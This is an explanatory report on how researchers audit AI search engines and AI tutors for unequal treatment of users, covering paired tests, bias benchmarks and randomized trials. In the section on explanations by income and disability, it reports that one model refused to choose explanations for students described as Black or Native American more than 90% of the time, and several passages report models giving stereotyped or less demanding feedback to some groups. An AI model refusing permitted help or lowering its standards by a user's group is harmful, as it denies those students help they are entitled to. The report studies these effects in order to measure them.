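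They also found that the code of some results pages contained overviews that Google had hidden from users, 157 in all. These were less relevant and less consistent with the snippets than the visible overviews. An auditor whose program read the code without checking what appeared on the screen would have included these hidden overviews in the assessment of Google.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing users, because it uses the same 500 questions in English and Chinese.

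| | Questions in Chinese | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu gave an AI overview | 82.0% | 4.0% |
| Google gave an AI overview | 97.6% | 97.0% |

Someone who asks Baidu a question in English is therefore far less likely to get a written answer. Whether that person is worse off depends on how good the overviews and the ordinary results are, which the researchers did not measure. Baidu is mainly a Chinese-language service, so people may not expect it to serve both languages equally.

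The audit focused on which websites get exposure. In Baidu's Chinese answers, one site supplied 27.1% of the references, compared with 6.6% for the top site in Google's Chinese answers. Baidu's most frequent sources included its own encyclopedia and question-and-answer service. Google's Chinese and English answers to the same question usually had similar meanings, but only 179 of the 5,341 sites cited appeared in both languages. Comparing only the text would therefore have missed most of the difference in which sites were cited.

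The table shows how close each study comes to testing fairness between users.

| Study | What it mainly measured | Closest comparison between users |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Consistency, medical warnings and sources | Five search locations |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicks and ended sessions | None between demographic groups |
| Li and colleagues | Availability of overviews and choice of sources | Two query languages |
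| Huang and colleagues | Choice of sources, wording and use of sources | None |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Choice of sources, coverage and stability | The US and Germany |

None of the five studies tested whether people of different ages, sexes or ethnic groups get equally good answers. Three of them (Hu et al., Chapekis et al. and Kirsten et al.) used data collected in 2025, so their percentages may no longer hold.

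### Separating unfairness from instability

An auditor could adapt the paired tests used on chatbots by sending a search engine the same question in two dialects, or from two accounts with different histories. This is difficult because AI-written answers change even when the same user repeats a question. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five systems that write answers. When the researchers repeated 4,706 queries two months later, only 18% of the web pages behind Google's AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% for the ordinary results. On questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", up to 27% of answers changed within five minutes.

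The auditor therefore has to repeat each search under the same account as well as under a different one. Let *d*<sub>between</sub> be the share of questions on which two accounts get different answers, and *d*<sub>within</sub> the share on which one account gets different answers when it asks twice. The difference

*d*<sub>between</sub> − *d*<sub>within</sub>

estimates how much disagreement the change of user adds. If two accounts disagree on 30% of questions, and each disagrees with itself on 27%, the change of user adds only about 3 points. An auditor who had searched once from each account would have blamed the user's identity for all 30.

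Even those 3 points would show only that the answers differ, not that one user got worse answers. To test whether one did, the auditor would have to check the answers against reliable sources, or give people from each group a task, such as finding out whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, and record how many reach the right conclusion.

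## Does an adaptive tutor teach different students differently?

An adaptive tutor is supposed to treat pupils differently, whereas a search engine that gives two people different answers to the same question may be at fault. An auditor has to find out whether the tutor treats pupils differently because of what they know or because of who they seem to be.

Many tutors choose exercises from a fixed bank, so the amount of practice is the main thing that varies between pupils. Tutors built on a language model also write hints, explanations and comments, which can vary in many more ways.

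### How a tutor decides that a pupil has learned something

A common method for choosing exercises is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill, such as adding fractions, or doesn't. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, describe its four parameters:

- the **prior**, the probability that a pupil knows the skill at the start
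- the **learning rate** *t*, the probability that a pupil who doesn't know the skill learns it during one exercise
- the **slip rate** *s*, the probability that a pupil who knows the skill gets an exercise wrong
- the **guess rate** *g*, the probability that a pupil who doesn't know it gets an exercise right.

After each answer, the tutor updates its estimate *p* that the pupil knows the skill. If the answer is correct, the new estimate is

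*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

The tutor then raises the estimate to *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t* to account for the chance that the pupil learned the skill during the exercise.

Suppose the prior is 0.5, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. With a learning rate of 0.1, it rises further to 0.84. A second correct answer takes it to 0.96. Most tutors stop at 0.95, so this pupil would move on to the next skill. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.20.

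These formulas don't include a pupil's sex, race or income, so a paired test that changed only the pupil's name would find no difference. The method can still be unfair, because a tutor typically uses the same four parameters for everyone.

### One learning rate for fast and slow learners

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow and fast learners who differed only in their learning rates, 0.05 for slow learners and 0.3 for fast ones. They fitted one set of parameters to a mixture of both, which gave a learning rate of about 0.1.

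With those parameters, the tutor's estimate for a pupil who gets the first four exercises right is 97%, which passes the threshold. With the correct parameters for each kind of pupil, the same four answers would have given 99% for a fast learner but only 84% for a slow one, who is more likely to have been guessing.

The table shows the results of using different rules to decide when pupils should move on. Unneeded exercises are those pupils did after they had learned the skill.

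| Rule | Slow learners who moved on without the skill | Fast learners who did | Unneeded exercises, slow | Unneeded exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of parameters for all | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The correct parameters for each kind | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

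A threshold of 0.95 allows about 5% of pupils to move on too early. In a class with equal numbers of fast and slow learners, the first rule moves only 2.9% of pupils on too early. That is fewer than the threshold allows, but nearly all of them are slow learners, which an auditor who checked only the overall figure would miss.

Small gaps can also build up over a course. In a course with 20 skills, if the mistakes were independent, about 68% of slow learners would move on too early at least once, compared with 6% of fast learners. The real effect could be larger when later skills depend on earlier ones.

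Knowledge tracing looks better when compared with ordinary teaching. A school that gave all pupils the same number of exercises would have to set an average of about 46 unneeded ones per pupil to get a gap as small as knowledge tracing does.

Doroudi and Brunskill count an outcome as fair when all groups reach the same level, however long it takes. This is the "equal final scores" standard from the fractions example. Someone who also cared about pupils' time might object to requiring five correct answers in a row, because this nearly closes the gap by giving everyone about ten unneeded exercises.

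### When the model of learning is wrong

Corbett and Anderson noticed in 1994 that their method overestimated what weaker pupils had learned. They adjusted the parameters for each pupil, but in later experiments weaker pupils still tended to get lower test scores, even though the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

A possible explanation is that pupils learn gradually, while knowledge tracing assumes that they learn a skill all at once. Doroudi and Brunskill tested this with simulated pupils whose chance of answering exercise *i* correctly was

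1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ + γ*i*)</sup>)

where θ is the pupil's starting ability and γ is how fast the pupil improves. When knowledge tracing judged that these pupils had mastered the skill, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next exercise right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting separate parameters to each kind of learner left the gap at 11 points.

A tutor that used the gradual model instead brought both kinds of learner to about 96%. It also worked for the original all-or-nothing learners, but the slow learners among them each did about 19 unneeded exercises.

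These were simulations, and slow learners are not a demographic group. The results would matter for fairness between, say, richer and poorer pupils if one group had been taught less well and so took longer to learn. There is some evidence of the same problem in a real product. Khan Academy, an online learning service, found in 2011 that pupils who needed more exercises to get ten right in a row were more likely to get the next one wrong. An auditor could run a similar check by giving pupils a few extra questions after the tutor moves them on, then comparing error rates between groups.

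### A paired test of whole tutoring conversations

For tutors that write their own replies, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, tested what happens when the tutor has information about the pupil's background. They used 907 maths questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. The test works like this:

1. Give the tutor a question and one fact about the pupil, for example "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class."
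2. Let the tutor talk to a simulated pupil for up to ten turns.
3. Repeat the conversation with a different description, such as "male".
4. Score both conversations and compare them.

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, always played the pupil. Its instructions described a struggling, unmotivated pupil who often asks for the answer, and did not mention the pupil's background. Real pupils may react quite differently, but keeping the simulated pupil fixed makes it easier to trace a difference to the tutor.

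The nine descriptions were female, male, immigrant, native-born, native English speaker, non-native English speaker, and from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The five tutors were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL 7B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini.

A judge model scored five aspects of teaching:

- whether the tutor recognised the pupil's mistake
- whether it avoided giving away the answer
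- whether it guided the pupil through smaller steps
- whether it left the pupil with something specific to do next
- whether it corrected mistakes tactfully.

A program also recorded four features of each conversation: the number of tutor turns, their average length, the share that contained a question, and how much the tutor wrote compared with the pupil. None of these has a correct value, but a difference between groups could show that the tutor gives some groups more attention than others. Three education researchers scored 180 tutor turns, and the judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the measure.

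### What the effect size means

To compare two groups, the researchers subtract one group's score from the other's on each question, then rank the differences by size, ignoring plus and minus signs. If *W*<sup>+</sup> is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences and *W*<sup>−</sup> is the sum for the negative ones, the effect size is

*r* = (*W*<sup>+</sup> − *W*<sup>−</sup>) / (*W*<sup>+</sup> + *W*<sup>−</sup>)

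Suppose the differences on four questions are +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1. Their ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so *W*<sup>+</sup> is 6, *W*<sup>−</sup> is 4 and *r* is 0.2. If every difference were positive, *r* would be 1.

Zhao and colleagues treat an effect of 0.10 or more in either direction as large enough to matter. But *r* measures how consistently the differences favour one group, not how big they are. If every difference in the example were ten times smaller, *r* would still be 0.2.

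### Language, immigration and names

Zhao and colleagues conclude that information about language and immigration produced larger gaps than information about gender or income. The table gives the size of the effect on the five teaching measures, ignoring its direction. The averages in the second column are calculated from the published figures for each tutor and subject.

| What differed in the description | Average | Largest case |
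|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.12 | 0.28 (DeepSeek, physics) |
| Immigration | 0.10 | 0.22 (DeepSeek, physics) |
| Family income | 0.10 | 0.18 (GPT-5 mini, physics) |
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.19 (GPT-5 mini, physics) |

The conclusion holds for language. For immigration it depends largely on DeepSeek, and across all the tutors immigration mattered no more than income did.

An average of 0.10 is also less impressive than it seems, because the researchers ignored the direction of each effect before averaging, so random variation alone would produce a figure above zero. When they measured an effect of almost exactly zero, its 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.10 to +0.10. Oddly, the interval was as wide for Llama as for GPT-5 mini, although they tested Llama on more than three times as many questions, which should normally make the interval narrower.

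Of the 300 separate effects on teaching, 56 had intervals that excluded zero, more than the about 15 expected by chance. Language accounted for 21 of the 56.

The effects did not consistently favour one group. DeepSeek gave more step-by-step guidance to one first-language group in chemistry and to the other in physics, so a company could not correct this by telling the tutor to give more help to pupils whose first language isn't English.

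In another test, the tutors received only a name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The average effect on teaching was about 0.07 in maths and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. Llama had reacted least when the researchers stated the pupil's background, but in the names test it had the largest effect of any tutor, 0.21, when two names differed in both gender and ethnicity. The test used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so it can't show whether the tutors were reacting to the group or to something particular about the name.

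The researchers also gave the tutor the wrong gender for the simulated pupil. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gender gap was larger than with the correct gender. Products that infer a pupil's background from earlier chats might therefore do extra harm when the inference is wrong.

### Does training a model to teach make it fairer?

TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained with rewards for good tutoring. Comparing the two models shows how this training affected the gaps between groups.

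| Effect size | Qwen2.5 7B | TutorRL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tactful correction, physics | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Giving away answers, chemistry | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Recognising mistakes, maths | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Recognising mistakes, physics | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Recognising mistakes, chemistry | 0.24 | 0.13 |

In physics, after the training, the tutor treated different groups of pupils more equally in how it corrected them, but less equally in whether it noticed their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training redistributed bias rather than removing it. That is mostly right, although the average effect across all teaching measures and subjects also fell, from 0.113 to 0.095. The gap by first language grew in all three subjects, and in maths it doubled from 0.07 to 0.14. A developer who checked only the tone of corrections would have thought the new model was clearly fairer.

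### Different comments on the same essay

Feedback on writing is easier to compare, because the auditor can give a model the same essay each time. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. They added one sentence about the writer, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino," and looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback.

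| Description of the pupil | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | No description | language, spelling, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Has a learning disability | No description | try, let's, shorter, simpler | analysis, reasoning, compelling |
| Black | White | experience, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, grammar |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel | data, detail, claim |
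| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, interesting, love | clarity, structure, nuanced |

GPT-3.5 suggested that one pupil described as Black write about how community service could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders". For the same essays, pupils described as Hispanic got more comments about English, much like those described as English language learners. Tan and colleagues found that several groups got more praise and less criticism. Earlier research had found that some human teachers also praise minority pupils more and criticize them less, partly because they fear seeming racist.

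For each description, the researchers took the 20 most distinctive words and measured how much of the feedback they made up. The share rose from 4.9% with no description to 8.7% for English language learners, and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black pupils. Some increase was guaranteed because the researchers chose the words for being more common in this same feedback, so the words themselves are better evidence than the size of the increase.

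Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. That is reassuring for a tutor that is given only a student's first name, but many schools record language needs, disabilities and past marks in the systems that tutoring software connects to.

### Changing "he" to "she"

A pupil's writing can also contain gendered words that have nothing to do with the pupil. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, replaced the male words in 300 essays with female ones, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboys" became "cowgirls", and did the reverse with 300 other essays. Six models then gave feedback on both versions of each essay.

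The researchers converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between lists. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a small to medium amount (0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations). Changing female words to male ones had no significant effect on this measure.

Some of the shift may come merely from models repeating words in the altered essays. One model's comments on an altered essay mentioned "Seagoing Cowgirls", for example, which changes the numbers without making the advice better or worse. This repetition should have had a similar effect in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain the whole asymmetry. But the two directions used different essays, and differences between those essays might explain it.

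In a second experiment, Du and colleagues kept the essays the same and described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed one. Three of the six models gave detectably different feedback. The researchers report that GPT-4o mini gave John more optional suggestions and Emily more direct orders, but the difference was slight. Phrases that leave the choice to the pupil had a rate of 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was not stated.

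Llama 3 8B showed a clearer difference in the first experiment. It used words such as "you" and "your" 8.5 times per 100 words on the original male versions and 15.8 times on the female ones. It tended to write about "the student" for the male versions and to address the pupil directly for the female ones. Some pupils might find direct address warmer, and others might find it less serious.

### Explanations by income and disability

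*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) looked at how hard models make their explanations when given 27 different descriptions of a student. It tested nine models, three of them in detail. In one task, the model chose from explanations that ranged from easy to hard. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers calculated the US school grade needed to read it.

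The differences were largest for income and, on one of two measures, for disability, and smallest for sex and race. The three main models followed stereotypes about income and disability when they wrote explanations. For example, GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student as swapping apples for oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might know about international investments.

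The pattern could reverse depending on the task. GPT-4o gave disabled students harder texts than other students when it chose between versions of news articles, but easier texts when it wrote explanations. A company that audited only one of these functions would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

The scores do not show how large the differences were. For each description, the researchers calculate

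*Z* = (*F* − average *F*) / standard deviation of *F*

where *F* is the difficulty level, and the average and standard deviation are taken over related descriptions, such as all the income levels. Suppose a model writes at grades 9, 10 and 11 for low-, middle- and high-income students. The *Z* scores are −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If it writes at grades 9.9, 10 and 10.1, they are exactly the same, though no student would notice the difference. An auditor would need to look at the original grades.

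Weissburg and colleagues also removed refusals before calculating the scores, though these may be the most serious problem. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for students described as Black or Native American, and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. A student who gets no explanation is worse off than one who gets an explanation at slightly the wrong level, so an audit should report refusals separately.

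### One tutor with different models inside

All these experiments used general-purpose or research models, not finished tutoring products. In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) audited a finished product, LiveHint AI, which guides pupils through maths problems from the publisher Carnegie Learning. Harvey and two of the other researchers had also run the audit of Amazon's Rufus.

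The company's director of AI engineering describes the audit in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The researchers kept the tutor the same but changed the language model inside it. They also varied the pupils' messages by adding statements such as "I am Spanish", adding typing errors and slang, or rewriting the messages in Indian English.

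The models behaved differently inside the same product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to switch to another language, for example to Spanish when a pupil mentioned Spain. It was also more likely to add explanations and use simpler words when a message had typing errors or slang. The choice of model can therefore change how a tutor treats pupils even when the lessons and the rest of the software stay the same. The director's account gives no rates, so it's unclear how often a pupil would notice these differences. LiveHint AI can use a different model for each part of the system, so its makers would need to repeat the audit whenever they replace one.

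### Is different feedback worse feedback?

Some differences can't be sensible adaptations, because no pupil benefits when a tutor misses a mistake or refuses to answer. The largest single effect in EduFair-Bench (0.63) was in physics, where DeepSeek recognised mistakes more consistently for pupils with one language background than for pupils with the other.

A tutor's use of simpler language is harder to judge. A pupil who makes typing errors may have trouble with English, in which case shorter sentences would help, or may just be typing quickly on a phone. Similarly, someone who writes "I am Spanish" in an English message has not asked for a reply in Spanish. Carnegie Learning lets pupils choose the language themselves, so the tutor doesn't have to guess.

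Changing how a tutor explains something is different from changing what it expects the pupil to do. Explaining an argument in shorter sentences to a pupil with a reading difficulty leaves the goal unchanged, but dropping comments on the argument, as the models tended to do for English language learners, lowers it. Tan and colleagues think that adapting to pupils' needs may be better than treating everyone alike, provided that teachers can see how and why the tutor does it. Weissburg and colleagues add that students, especially those from marginalised groups, tend to do better with a teacher they can relate to. A familiar example might therefore help some pupils, although it could insult others.

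An auditor could test whether a tutor is adapting to a pupil's needs by giving it better information, such as a record of the pupil's previous essays, and checking whether the pupil's label still affects its teaching.

| Share of comments about the argument | No record | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled an English language learner | 30% | 50% |
| No label | 55% | 52% |
| Gap | 25 points | 2 points |

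Here the tutor was using the label in place of information about the pupil's writing, so the remedy is to give it the pupil's record. If the gap had stayed at 25 points when both pupils had identical records, the tutor would have been giving the label more weight than the evidence, and the company would have good reason to remove the label.

Experienced teachers could also read each essay with both sets of comments, without seeing the label, and judge which set deals with the essay's most important weaknesses. If they consistently preferred the comments written without a label, that would be strong evidence that the labelled pupil got worse feedback. But teachers can misjudge what helps a particular pupil, so the best evidence would come from randomly assigning real pupils one kind of comment or the other and comparing what they wrote next.

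## Which students learn more, and how can a trial show it?

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a whole tutor. In a randomized trial, they decide by chance which pupils or classes get it, give everyone the same exam some weeks later and compare the scores. The result reflects everything that happens in between, including how good the tutor is, how the teacher uses it and whether pupils open it. The adaptive-learning manager who compared tutors with drugs in 2019 wanted this kind of evidence.

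Random assignment matters because keen pupils tend to use a tutor more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 Arizona pupils who had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But the study didn't assign pupils at random, so the frequent users may just have been more motivated.

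Teachers can affect which students benefit from an AI tool. In a trial described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, pupils whose teachers had an AI teaching assistant felt less motivated to learn, and those with weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. An auditor who tested only the assistant's answers would have missed both effects.

Groups may also differ in how much they use a tutor. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations for anyone who uses it and does nothing for anyone else. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B use it, offering it to everybody raises the average score by 0.12 standard deviations in group A and 0.06 in group B. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone offered the tutor with everyone not offered it, would detect this difference. An analysis of users alone would show the same gain in both groups. The intention-to-treat result is usually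 more relevant to fairness, because a tutor that one group avoids isn't serving that group well.

### When everyone gains and the gap grows

The effect on a group is its average score with the tutor minus its average score without it. To compare two groups, researchers subtract one effect from the other:

(A with tutor − A without) − (B with tutor − B without)

The scores below are invented.

| | Without the tutor | With the tutor | Effect |
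|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who started strong | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Pupils who started weak | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Gap | 20 | 26 | 6 |

Both groups learn more, but the gap grows by 6 points. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is 7 points, and a reader can't tell from that average how the gap changed. A head teacher who wants everyone to learn as much as possible might buy this tutor, while one who wants weaker pupils to catch up might spend the money on something else.

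The measured difference in gains also depends on the test. If strong pupils already get nearly full marks, they have little room to show a gain, and the same tutor could appear to close the gap.

### Who gained in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the maths classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Pupils in those classes shared a device in pairs for two of their four weekly lessons over eight weeks, while the other classes had ordinary lessons. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

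Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Pupils who started with better maths scores gained more. The estimated effect was about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one below.

Two pupils from the same school and grade who started one standard deviation apart finished about 0.19 apart in ordinary classes, but 0.38 apart in Gemini classes. This matches the invented example, where both groups gain and the gap widens.

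Google and Fab AI compared the effect in five ways. The table gives each result with a 95% confidence interval, mostly calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra standard deviation in starting maths score | 0.195 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| Grade 8 minus grade 7 | 0.429 | 0.14 to 0.71 |
| Girls minus boys | 0.083 | −0.10 to 0.27 |
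| Older than usual for the grade minus others | 0.041 | −0.11 to 0.19 |
| Each extra standard deviation in starting reading score | −0.027 | −0.15 to 0.10 |

Google and Fab AI registered an analysis plan for the trial that included the comparison by grade, though they calculated it differently than planned. They do not say whether they had planned the comparison by starting maths score, which is the one they emphasise. That finding is still fairly strong, because its p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after correcting for all five comparisons.

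The result by grade is stranger, and the paper discusses it much less. Gemini raised grade 8 scores by 0.35 standard deviations but lowered grade 7 scores by 0.08, which was also statistically significant. The standard error for grade 7 was less than a third of that for the whole trial, even though only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7. The usual formula for standard errors tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few classes, so the apparent harm may be due to chance.

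The findings on grade and starting score may also overlap. Both grades took the same test, so grade 8 pupils probably started with higher scores. A benefit limited to grade 8 would then look like a benefit for stronger pupils. Analysing grade and starting score together could help separate their effects.

In their comparison, Google and Fab AI did not detect larger gains among better readers. This gives little support to their suspicion that weak reading is one of the main barriers for pupils who start behind.

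### When few students use the tutor

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied pupils who had fallen behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions for two school years. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, many of which used other practice software.

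The programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. The gains were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so they are weak evidence that Khanmigo itself helped.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, focuses on a larger figure, 0.14, which is the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Pupils could leave the remedial sessions once they had improved, so the smaller figures include many who no longer used the programme. Both kinds of estimate are legitimate, but an auditor comparing groups has to use the same kind for each. The 0.14 could be too high, because it assumes that pupils stop benefiting when they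 leave.

Oreopoulos and Low planned in advance to compare effects by pupils' characteristics, grade and starting achievement. All the differences were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the confidence intervals rule out only large differences, so the trial does not show that all groups benefited equally.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, a difference significant only at the 10%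 level.

The estimated losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students, who are the first in their families to go to university. Liu and colleagues mention this difference in their abstract but don't say there whether they had planned the comparison. They describe the evidence for other group differences in the effect as generally limited.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) finds the main result, a drop of 0.37 standard deviations, hard to believe because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If those students accounted for the whole drop, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1%.

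The assistant could have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors taught differently because they had it. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only 30 instructors and some mark more strictly than others. The assistant also did little tutoring in the usual sense, since only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one.

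The university had considered offering the assistant to all 40,000 students but has held back. Its provost, who co-wrote the paper, said the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

Other trials make it unlikely that AI tutors generally lower students' results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised written exams. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.19 across 14 other studies.

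### Why group differences need so many students

Suppose a trial randomly assigns *n* students to two equal halves, and test scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average effect is

2 / √*n*

With 1,000 students, this is about 0.06. Now suppose the researchers want to know whether the effect differs between two equally large groups, such as men and women. Each group has only half the students, so the effect on each is less certain, and subtracting one effect from the other combines both uncertainties. The standard error of the difference is

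4 / √*n*

or about 0.13 with 1,000 students.

Real differences between groups are also often smaller than the average effect. If a difference is half the size of the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, researchers must cut that standard error to a quarter to detect the difference as reliably as the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes 16 times as many students. If 1,000 students are just enough to detect the average effect, the researchers need 16,000 to detect the difference.

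Small groups make the problem worse. If one group makes up 10% of the 1,000 students, the standard error of the difference rises to about 0.21.

A small trial also tends to exaggerate the differences it detects. With a standard error of 0.13, only a difference of about 0.25 or more passes the usual 5% threshold. If the true difference is 0.1, any significant result will be at least about 2.5 times too large, and it may even favour the wrong group. Testing many groups also adds false alarms, as in the Chilean surname test. Planning comparisons in advance helps because readers can see how many the researchers intended, and the researchers can't highlight only the most striking one.

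These calculations assume that researchers assign students individually. Assigning whole classes makes the estimate of the average effect less certain, because everyone in a class shares a teacher. The Sierra Leone analysis included 1,423 pupils, and assigning them individually would have given a standard error of about 0.05. The actual standard error was 0.115, about what a trial of 300 individually assigned pupils would give.

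This problem affects comparisons between groups within the same classes less. A good teacher raises the scores of both boys and girls, so much of the teacher's influence cancels out when researchers subtract the effect for one group from the effect for the other. In Sierra Leone, the standard error for the difference in effect between girls and boys was 0.093, lower than the one for the average effect.

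The same reasoning gives some support to the Maryland finding on first-generation students. A strict marker would lower everyone's grades, so chance differences between instructors are less likely to explain why one group lost more. But "more than twice" is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, and the difference between them, with its confidence interval, would be more informative.

### Reading online experiments for inequality

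Web companies constantly run randomized trials, usually called A/B tests, in which some users get a new version of a product and others keep the old one. These tests can include millions of people, which largely solves the problem of sample size. But companies usually judge the result by an average, such as clicks per user.

In 2020 Saint-Jacques and colleagues at LinkedIn proposed measuring inequality in the same experiments, in *Fairness through Experimentation*. They used the Atkinson index, which economists developed to study incomes. If *x* is the benefit each user gets, one version of the index is

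1 − (average of √*x*)² / average of *x*

The index is 0 when everyone benefits equally and rises as the benefits become more unequal. Suppose everyone who uses the old version of a search engine finds 4 useful answers a week. With the new version, half of users find 9 and the other half find 1.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average useful answers | 4 | 5 |
| Average square root | 2 | 2 |
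| Atkinson index | 0 | 0.2 |

The average rises by 25%, but half of the users are much worse off. By this version of the index, the new search engine rates no higher than one that gives everyone 4 useful answers. The formula includes a moral judgement, because the company could choose a version that gives more or less weight to the users who benefit least.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied their method to thousands of LinkedIn experiments over more than a year. A company can calculate the index without knowing anyone's race or sex, so it can look for growing inequality without collecting sensitive data. For the same reason, the index can't show which groups lose. If all the users with 9 useful answers were men and all those with 1 were women, the index would be the same as if sex made no difference.

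Researchers can also look at the whole range of scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised the average test score, mainly by raising scores in the middle of the range. The lowest and highest scores changed little. Someone who saw only the average might assume that the weakest students had gained too.

Similar analyses of experiments on search engines and chatbots are hard to find in published research. Microsoft's audit of Bing used records of ordinary searches, and OpenAI's study of names compared chatbot answers without measuring what users did with them. Google's trial in Sierra Leone is closer because it measured who benefited from a chatbot, but it took place in supervised lessons, so it is poor evidence about people who use Gemini on their own.

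A/B tests also depend on what the company counts as a benefit. Clicks are as ambiguous here as they were in the Bing audit, and an inequality index is no better than the measure it is calculated from.

### The limits of experimenting on users

The researchers in Sierra Leone obtained approval from an ethics committee, consent from parents and teachers, and agreement from the pupils. People in A/B tests often do not know they are taking part. In 2012 Facebook changed how much emotional content nearly 690,000 people saw in their feeds, to find out whether it affected what they wrote. There was an outcry when the results were published in 2014, partly because the company had relied on users' acceptance of its general terms as consent.

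Some people object to withholding a promising product from half of the participants, but their objection assumes that the product helps. If the Maryland results are right, the students without the assistant were better off. Pupils in Sierra Leone seem to have felt that being left out was unfair, since one teacher described asking those without Gemini to be patient. A school can reduce this unfairness by giving the comparison group access later if the product turns out to work.

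A trial is harder to justify when researchers expect harm. A company should not show demeaning answers to thousands of people just to measure how upset they get. Paired tests and other methods that don't expose users are better for studying such harms, although they reveal less about the consequences.

A product can also change before its trial ends. Google switched Gemini to a newer model for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial. Partway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and later redesigned it because too few pupils were asking for help. A school buying either product today would get a different version from the one tested.

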